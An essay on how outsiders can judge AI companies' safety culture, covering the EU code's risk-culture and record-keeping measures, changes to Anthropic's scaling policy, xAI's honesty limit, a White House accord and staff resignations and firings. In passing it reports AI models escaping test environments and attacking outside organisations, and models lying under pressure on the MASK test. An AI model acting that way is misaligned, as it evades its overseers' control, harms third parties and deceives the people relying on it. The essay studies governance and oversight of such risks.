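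None of the seven examples is compulsory. The measure lists them as examples and joins them with "and/or", so a company that has never surveyed its staff has not broken the code if it promotes a healthy culture in some other way. This flexibility makes some sense, because the members of a six-person safety team, for instance, would be fairly easy to identify from their answers to an anonymous survey. But it also makes companies hard to compare, since one may offer survey results and another its bonus terms.

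A company can also describe a good culture without having one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on the EU chapter to write its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. The example includes a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. It is useful to companies that want to comply, but a real company could quickly adapt that section, so an official who found one like it in the company's framework would learn very little about how its staff behave.

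### Names on an organisation chart

CSET describes risk culture as something the code expects beyond its formal structures. Measure 8.1 sets out those structures, and an inspector can check them much more easily. It follows the three lines model closely and presumes that a company has complied if it gives out four jobs in this way:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
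- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates, and pass parts of the job down to the managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with this work and checks it. This person must not also run research or products.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance, meaning an independent party's reasoned conclusion that a claim or control is sound. An internal audit team supports this person, with outside auditors where appropriate.

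To check these, the inspector needs the organisation chart, some job descriptions and the board's minutes. If the chief risk officer also runs product development, the company loses the presumption, even if she is very worried about AI.

Measure 8.3 has no equivalent presumption, so no list of steps guarantees that a company has met the rule on culture. This stops companies from treating the rule as a checklist, but it also makes the rule hard to enforce, because an official who thinks a company's culture is poor can't point to a step it missed.

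Measure 8.1 does not give the chief risk officer the power to stop a release, and she could hold the title with three staff and no budget. Measure 8.2 partly addresses this by making the board responsible for ensuring that the people assigned to manage risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company's accounts should show whether they did.

Formal rules can also help the culture. A risk officer can object to a launch more easily if the head of products is not her boss. Specific standards help more junior staff to object, too. An appendix to the chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The tester who complained about two days could have quoted that figure to her manager instead of relying on his respect for her judgement.

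### What the company has to keep

Measure 10.1 requires companies to write detailed descriptions of the model's design, how it fits into larger AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. Companies must have these records ready for the AI Office and keep them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

They must also keep track of the processes, measures and "key decisions" in their work on risk, and of their reasons for choosing particular methods. In the invented release file, the head of research decided on 16 June to go ahead without an outside attack on the filter. That is clearly a key decision. The tester's objection of 14 May is less clearly one, because she was not deciding anything.

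Companies don't have to collect this second group of records in one place, and may assemble them when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but a company explaining in October a decision it made in June can draw on everything it has learned since, including what the official seems worried about. She should therefore ask for the original, dated messages.

Measure 10.1 does not mention survey results or reporting logs. A company that uses them to show a healthy culture would need to keep them as evidence that it follows the chapter, but otherwise it could probably throw them away.

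The most revealing record may be the safety framework review, which is required in a different part of the chapter. At least once a year after releasing a model, a company must review its framework and list "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". A review that never lists a lapse deserves suspicion, as does a file that records no disagreement.

The public will see much less of the evidence about a company's risk culture than the AI Office. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the publication rule does not mention evidence about culture. An official might read the full results of a company survey that its customers never learn about.

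### Where good faith still counts

A company must give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and documents the evidence. Measure 7.7 lets a company send the report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office "considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith".

An official would struggle to defend this kind of judgement of character to a competing company. The AI Office could rely on companies' records, such as whether their earlier reports were complete and on time, but the measure does not specify what evidence should count.

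The favour is fairly small. The company must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it is releasing the model and how the model changes the wider picture of risk. But it can send other parts later, including the detailed risk analysis and any reports by outside evaluators, which an official would need to check the company's reasons. If the invented company released its model on 30 June, this evidence could arrive around 21 July, after three weeks of public use. Even when the full report is on time, the AI Office does not get to approve the release in advance.

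The Commission also said that during the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every promise. That was a reasonable way to introduce a long and unfamiliar code. Because it applied to everyone who signed, officials did not have to judge whose worries were real.

### How the promise changed

While drafting the code, the experts made the rule on culture stricter and the protection for whistleblowers looser. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), about 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, campaigners, academics and governments.

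| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk culture | Encouraged | Required, with five example signs; following certain international or American standards is enough | Required, with seven examples; no standard is automatically enough |
| Retaliation | Companies with more than 50 employees promise the protections in EU whistleblower law | A separate promise not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities | One of the seven examples |
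| Outside assessment before release | Only if the model may add new risks or the company lacks expertise | For every systemic risk identified, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe | The same basic rule, but only for tests of the model |
| Late reports | Not allowed | Not allowed | Up to 15 business days, if the company is acting in good faith |

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) added the passage on risk culture after stakeholders suggested it, but made it voluntary. The draft also proposed indicators that would have given outsiders better evidence than anything in the final rule on culture. Companies would have recorded how many whistleblower reports about AI they received, what kinds of concern these raised, and how long they took to reply and to act. A regulator could then have compared how quickly different companies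 responded.

The indicators were only suggestions. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) dropped all of them in the next version, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and said they had sharpened the duties to report to the AI Office instead. They explained in the draft's notes that some stakeholders had found the rules on responsibility too prescriptive, partly because they mistook the indicators for requirements.

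Stakeholders also asked which existing standards would satisfy the code, and the third draft named some for culture. One was part of the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which calls for teams to be committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk. A company would have proved that it had a healthy risk culture by meeting a standard that calls for one, so an official would still have had to work out whether the company met that standard. The final text dropped this option.

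The second draft of the code repeated the main duties in the EU's whistleblower directive, such as confirming within seven days that the company has received a report. Some stakeholders objected that a summary might differ from the law and confuse people, while small companies and civil society groups wanted to keep the reference. The experts drafting the code moved the reference to the background and wrote a short, separate promise not to retaliate. In the final text, that promise became one example of a healthy culture, with a longer list of forbidden reprisals.

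This matters less than it may seem, because the directive is binding and already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. But if a worker wants to report a danger that breaks no rule, a firm promise would have helped her more than an example that her employer can replace with a survey.

### What companies and campaigners wanted

Stakeholders disagreed more sharply about outside assessment than about risk culture. According to the notes in the second draft, AI companies said there were too few qualified assessors, that the work might be unnecessary and burdensome, and that the rule might become a system of official approval. Other stakeholders wanted compulsory outside testing before release.

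An industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, so the code should encourage external testing, not require it. It also pointed out that the science of evaluation was young and that there were no agreed standards for judging assessors. The drafters kept the requirement for external evaluation, but a company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can still release its model. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

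The final text also narrowed the role of outside evaluators. The third draft called for them to assess systemic risk, including by testing the model, whereas the final appendix calls only for the tests. The evaluators therefore have no duty to find out whether staff feel able to object. Measure 8.1 allows for outside auditors who could check this, but only "as appropriate".

The same industry submission asked the drafters to remove the duty to report near misses, events that almost became serious incidents. It said companies should spend their limited resources on confirmed incidents. Reports of near misses are some of the best evidence about culture, because staff have to notice the events and be willing to mention them. The final text kept a weaker duty to report patterns, such as data on near misses, that companies find while monitoring a model and that seem connected to a serious incident.

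The submission did not complain about risk culture or retaliation. One document cannot show what the whole industry thought, but this one fits with the objections in the drafters' notes. Companies mostly resisted duties to bring in outsiders, publish information or do regular paperwork. A general promise to promote a healthy culture required none of these, so perhaps few companies thought it worth opposing.

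The second draft of the code would have required companies to check, six months after a release, whether they had followed their own frameworks. The third draft dropped this requirement after complaints that it created work without much benefit. The final text restored it as part of the yearly review, so companies now have to list their lapses.

Some campaigners thought the drafts were already too weak. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, warned that the third draft would "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Its main concerns were transparency and fundamental rights, so it did not press for a stronger rule on culture either.

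### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the limit, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

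The Commission has not fined anyone yet. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents from the same summer as California's first test. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the requests as the first test of the EU's rules.

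*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for these events, because the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such research. Both companies signed the code, which covers a model's whole life, including its development. If the exemption applies to the escapes, that part of the code goes beyond the law, and the Commission could not fine the companies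 for breaking it.

The code covers a broader range of incidents that companies should report than SB 53 does. Signatories promise to send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including cyberattacks, even if nobody was hurt. The chapter adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for staff to argue for sending one.

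The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. None of the reported questions was about risk culture. It makes sense to establish the facts first, but the code's examples suggest what officials could ask next. If an employee used OpenAI's internal channel to warn that agents had escaped, the log should show when she did so, who read her report and what they did about it. An empty log would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody noticed the agents or that someone did and thought it safer to say nothing.

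## Did voluntary safety promises hold when they became costly?

SB 53 and the EU code both leave AI companies to write many of their own safety promises. Outsiders therefore get some of their best evidence of a company's sincerity from how it acts when keeping a promise could lose it money or market position. Such evidence is still scarce because few promises have reached the point where a company must act on them, and a company can revise a promise before then.

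### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards were meant to stop people with basic technical training from using a model to make weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

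| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | If a model in training needs ASL-3 security that is not yet in place, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic will delay a model that could double the pace of AI progress if it has a clear lead, or if its safeguards fall short of those of competitors who all have strong ones |
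| Safeguards for much more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic | Partly recommendations for the whole industry, which "we cannot commit to following" unilaterally |
| Careless competitors | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if it admits the overall risk and presses the US government to act | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain its reasoning in a public report |
| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards with each release | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments" |

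The old promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version widened this exception. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to strong future safeguards but could weaken them if competitors were careless. It now commits to weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

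The new policy justifies the change mainly by competition. The argument is that if Anthropic paused while careless developers continued, those developers would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose three companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If one stops and the others continue as before, the total falls from three points to two. But if the other two take over its customers and become more reckless, so that each adds 1.6 points, the total rises to 3.2. Anthropic's argument depends on something like the second case. It may be right, but a company that only wanted to keep selling would make the same argument, and outsiders have no good way to measure the risks.

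Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The American government had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

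Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without a pause, potentially for years, or something close to a pause. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

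This testimony is valuable because it describes how people who care about safety can be tempted to misread their own tests. The temptation arose because the company that would suffer from a pause also decided whether its models had crossed the threshold for one. Anthropic dealt with this mostly by removing the pause. It could also have let someone else make the decision, but the new policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, has also been able to request a review.

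The timing also raises the question of whether Anthropic dropped a threshold because its models were getting close to it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully replace a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". The policy treated that ability as a threshold. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped both the threshold and the required case, and kept only a much higher threshold for AI research. That resembles the invented company that raised its threshold the day after a bad result. There is also an innocent explanation, since Karnofsky had wanted a rewrite long before this model existed. Outsiders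 can ask about the timing only because Anthropic keeps the old versions of the policy and its dated updates online.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argued that it had broken important promises that people had relied on. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had once rebuked a critic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quoted Oliver Habryka, another critic, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would prevent the company from backing out of its commitments. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, though he notes that the policy always allowed revisions. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company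 accountable for breaking a promise.

Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the change, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. Karnofsky adds that a company with little interest in safety would probably keep such a promise on paper and abandon it once keeping it hurt the company. If so, an early and open revision is some evidence of sincerity. But a cynical company that expected to reach a threshold within two years would also have reason to drop the promise before anyone could point to a particular dangerous model. According to the new policy, the situation it was preparing for had "not yet arisen", so nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have paused.

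A regulator who had relied on that commitment to pause would have lost it whichever explanation was true. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but a company doesn't need a policy to do that. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic still declines to make the commitment unilaterally.

### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework with a generous limit on dishonesty. The company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test that measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs. The test first establishes those beliefs with neutral questions, then pressures the model to say something else, for example by telling it to defend a company in a scandal.

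One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that xAI said the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do.

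xAI's defence has something to it, because a programmer may not care whether a coding tool would lie in a press release. But the company could have written an exception for coding models into its framework a week earlier, before it needed one. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be the rate of lying if it fell just below the limit.) If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move a score by three points either way, so 49% is hardly different from 51%. Chance can't explain 71.9%.

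Outsiders can learn little from this about what xAI's staff believed. They may have valued honesty and thought that coding models were a separate case. Or the company may have picked a limit mainly because it was six months late with the framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. Outsiders could see that the result of 71.9 exceeded the limit of 50 without knowing which explanation was true.

Google's framework promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". This promise was harder to enforce than xAI's 50% figure because Google could argue about what counts as "material". In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When Gallagher asked whether Google had published new evaluations, it first answered that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later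 added that it had done further safety tests.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

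1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

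This is close to the three lines model, with a mandatory outside auditor added. On paper, it asks for more than SB 53, which requires no audit. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. It doesn't penalize a company that never hires an auditor, and it assigns no outside body to check compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that he also compared it to a constitution, although a constitution normally has courts to enforce it.

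The companies were under pressure to sign an agreement because the president wanted one and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. The promise also added fairly little to at least one company's existing commitments, since Anthropic's own policy already called for an outside review of its procedures about once a year.

The signatures are almost useless as evidence of sincerity. Amodei, who had just called for a slowdown, and Huang, who was far less worried, signed the same text. Signing was about equally easy for both, so by Spence's test it doesn't help distinguish sincere signers from insincere ones. The signatories and the White House also disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

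The accord's text is still useful because outsiders can check whether a company has followed parts of it. A journalist could ask each of the six companies who its outside auditor is, when the auditor last reported and which directors sit on the committee. A company that falsely named an auditor might also break SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The vaguer parts of the accord will be harder to check, because almost any company could say it monitors its models, and the companies are left to agree on standards among themselves.

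### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic kept one expensive promise under the policy it later rewrote. In May 2025, it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, as the policy required, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It could have used uncertainty as an excuse to wait, since it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. More than nine months later, despite a large trial, it still had none.

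Karnofsky describes how much work this took. Researchers developed classifiers, AI filters that block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the model. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decided who should get an exemption. Partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of the people whose help was needed were busy and had their own views of what was dangerous.

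Karnofsky, a senior employee at Anthropic, believes the company would not have protected its models this well without something very much like the Responsible Scaling Policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. This is a problem for the strong claim that a safety culture is enough on its own, because Anthropic probably had as many worried employees as any AI company, and he thinks they still needed a written rule.

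Anthropic also narrowed the promise shortly before keeping it. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that handle model weights. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic said that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risk, because its weapons scenarios involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it in the same month that it had to meet the standard. Outsiders could see the change in the policy's changelog.

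The safeguards survived the 2026 rewrite. Version 3.0 promises to maintain or improve them whatever competitors do, and Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. Anthropic kept these safeguards, having described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, but withdrew the promise that might have stopped it from training new models for years. A sincere company might do that if it thought a pause would backfire, but so might a company that valued safety only up to a point.

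When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it made a smaller promise that was easier to check. It committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable. Anyone could tell whether Anthropic had kept this promise, because it specified both the document and the models that required one. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, in the same update in which it admitted how hard it had become to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for AI research. The report took staff time and exposed the company to criticism, but this was a far smaller burden than delaying a launch would have been.

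Anthropic has also reported its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin its policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Manheim and colleagues advise auditors to look for admissions like this, though this one probably caused Anthropic little more than some embarrassment. Anthropic then relaxed several of the rules it had failed to meet, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued that rushing tests made them worse, which may be true, but relaxing a rule after failing to meet it also makes the rule easier to keep next time.

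By April 2026 Anthropic had also met two of the goals it set in February by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on its data retention policies. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, so the more detailed goals that replaced the security research goal should be a better test.

The most expensive stand was Anthropic's, over how customers could use a model rather than when to release it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one.

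Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic deserved credit for confronting the Pentagon, even from readers who thought its choices unwise. He finds more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later. The dispute may have won Anthropic admirers among its customers and staff, so it is imperfect evidence that the company acted on principle. Still, a company that cared only about money would have been much less likely to confront the Pentagon, so the dispute is better evidence of sincerity than anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy. It is weaker evidence that the same leaders would hold back a finished model while a competitor sold one.

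## What can employees tell outsiders about a company's culture?

Some employees of an AI company will see its leaders decide whether to hold back a finished model, which few outsiders will see. Employees also see what happens to a colleague who asks for more testing. Their testimony is probably the most direct evidence of the company's culture that outsiders can get without going inside. But employees have their own interests, and those who speak to outsiders are seldom typical of those who don't.

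Outsiders can learn more from what an employee saw, such as a manager dismissing a warning, than from her overall opinion of the company. Documents and other witnesses may confirm or contradict her account of what she saw. Her opinion depends on her judgement and on how much of the company she knew.

### Early warnings from OpenAI

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as head of alignment at OpenAI, where his team worked on keeping AI systems under human control. Fortune (2024) quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Lawfare reported his complaint that the team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team he co-led. This complaint is easier to check than his broader claim about safety culture, because the company's logs would show how much computing power the team received.

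A Lawfare article argued that the best explanation for the departures was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That may be right, but managers who lose a fight over resources often conclude that their employer has the wrong priorities, and some of them are mistaken. Leike also joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and noted that the signatories gave few details. The lack of detail made the letter weaker evidence, but readers should expect it if the complaint was true. The letter gave outsiders a good reason to ask OpenAI to release its staff from the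 agreements, but much less help in judging how carefully the company tested its models.

### What 1,100 signatures show

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That is about ten times as many as signed the workers' letter on SB 1047.

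The letter is good evidence that many people at these companies sincerely worry about AI, but poor evidence of how any one company handles that worry, because a signatory might work on a careful team or a reckless one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month, so widespread worry in the industry did not prevent a serious failure. Signing takes courage at first but becomes safer as the list grows, because a company can hardly punish hundreds of people at once. Later signatures therefore mostly show how common the opinion is.

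Staff opinion seems to have changed some decisions. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's policies are ultimately based on what it sees in its own technology.

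If the employees' account is accurate, it is some evidence of a healthy culture, because people challenged their leaders and the leaders listened. But these people had unusual bargaining power. Competition for the most sought-after researchers had driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company may listen to scientists it can't replace and still ignore a junior tester.

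### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Curi reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly endorsed these concerns.

Their support makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy former employee, and it counts against Anthropic's safety practices. It also reflects well on one part of Anthropic's culture, since the staff evidently felt able to support a public attack on their employer. Outsiders should weigh the two points separately, because a company can tolerate criticism for years without acting on it.

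David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more useful here, because his complaint was about culture itself. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and led transparency work on its safety team. He led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his view as blaming the culture rather than a missing rule. A week after the essay, he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI, according to Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

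In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". But he thought OpenAI took less care than necessary "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. If he is right, OpenAI's culture was inadequate even though many of its employees were sincere.

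OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures are controls, so the reply hardly addresses whether staff have enough time to be careful. Outsiders may at least be able to check some of these measures. A better answer would have been that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. One cancelled launch doesn't refute Robinson, but it is evidence that OpenAI would sometimes stop when a model failed a test.

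Robinson was in a good position to see how much time the company left between launches, but less able to judge the engineering. In *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), the journalist Josh Marshall notes that Robinson is neither a data scientist nor a programmer. His job was to explain the engineers' work to outsiders. Marshall found him unusually credible because he had arrived in 2023 as a sceptic about both AI's promise and the warnings of doom. But Marshall also suspected that anyone who works somewhere for three years absorbs many of its assumptions. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, vouched for him as wise, principled and pragmatic. That helps readers who trust Matias but is of little use to a regulator.

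爱范儿 quotes another reader who wanted everybody who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This is a sensible request, though the answer could make their criticism either more or less credible. Criticism is more credible from a person who still owns shares, and so loses money if it hurts the company, than from one who has already sold millions' worth and can afford to speak.

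### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

On 1 October 2026, two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the trust its work depends on. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 9 October that the dismissals "were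 not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what each person had done.

The researchers deny the charge, writing in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they did not believe they had "engaged with external parties outside the mandates of our jobs". Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". ABC News and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, report their accounts.

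| Researcher | The researcher's account | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Talking to METR was his job | His messages to METR and his instructions from OpenAI |
| Balesni | OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had removed sensitive details before sharing material | The original documents and the versions he shared |
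| Wang | She accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes | Computer logs and the time of her report |

Koch, who wrote the article with two colleagues, helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral. He points out that OpenAI reportedly fired people for sharing information with evaluators just after it signed the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators. That looks bad, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still hand over something the company never agreed to share.

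OpenAI may also have had a good reason for saying so little, since a full explanation could reveal the information it wanted to protect or embarrass the three further. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that there should be limits on safety researchers' freedom to disclose technical secrets. But 爱范儿 reports that he thought the type of information mattered a great deal, and that OpenAI had not said enough about it. He was right, because describing the type of document would have given outsiders some idea of whether the penalty was fair without revealing its contents.

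The dismissals could frighten other staff even if they were justified. An employee at OpenAI in October knew that three outspoken colleagues had lost their jobs, and that at least two of them blamed their contact with outside organisations. If she couldn't tell what they had done wrong, she would probably avoid outside organisations altogether. The researchers wrote in their letter that they feared the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had chilled a culture that used to encourage people to speak freely and disagree openly.

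### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

Employees who leave a company differ from those who stay in ways that distort what outsiders hear. Fortune (2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI were still at OpenAI. As an invented example, suppose 20 of the original 30 thought the company was careless and the other ten were satisfied, and that 12 of the critics and two of the satisfied employees left. About 86% of those who left would then think the company was careless, compared with 50% of those who stayed and 67% of the original group.

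A journalist who interviewed all 14 leavers would find that 86% thought the company careless, while someone who asked the 16 stayers would find that 50% did. The figure for the original team was 67%, so asking only the leavers overstates the discontent and asking only the stayers understates it. The company could report that opinion on the team had improved, although nobody had changed their mind.

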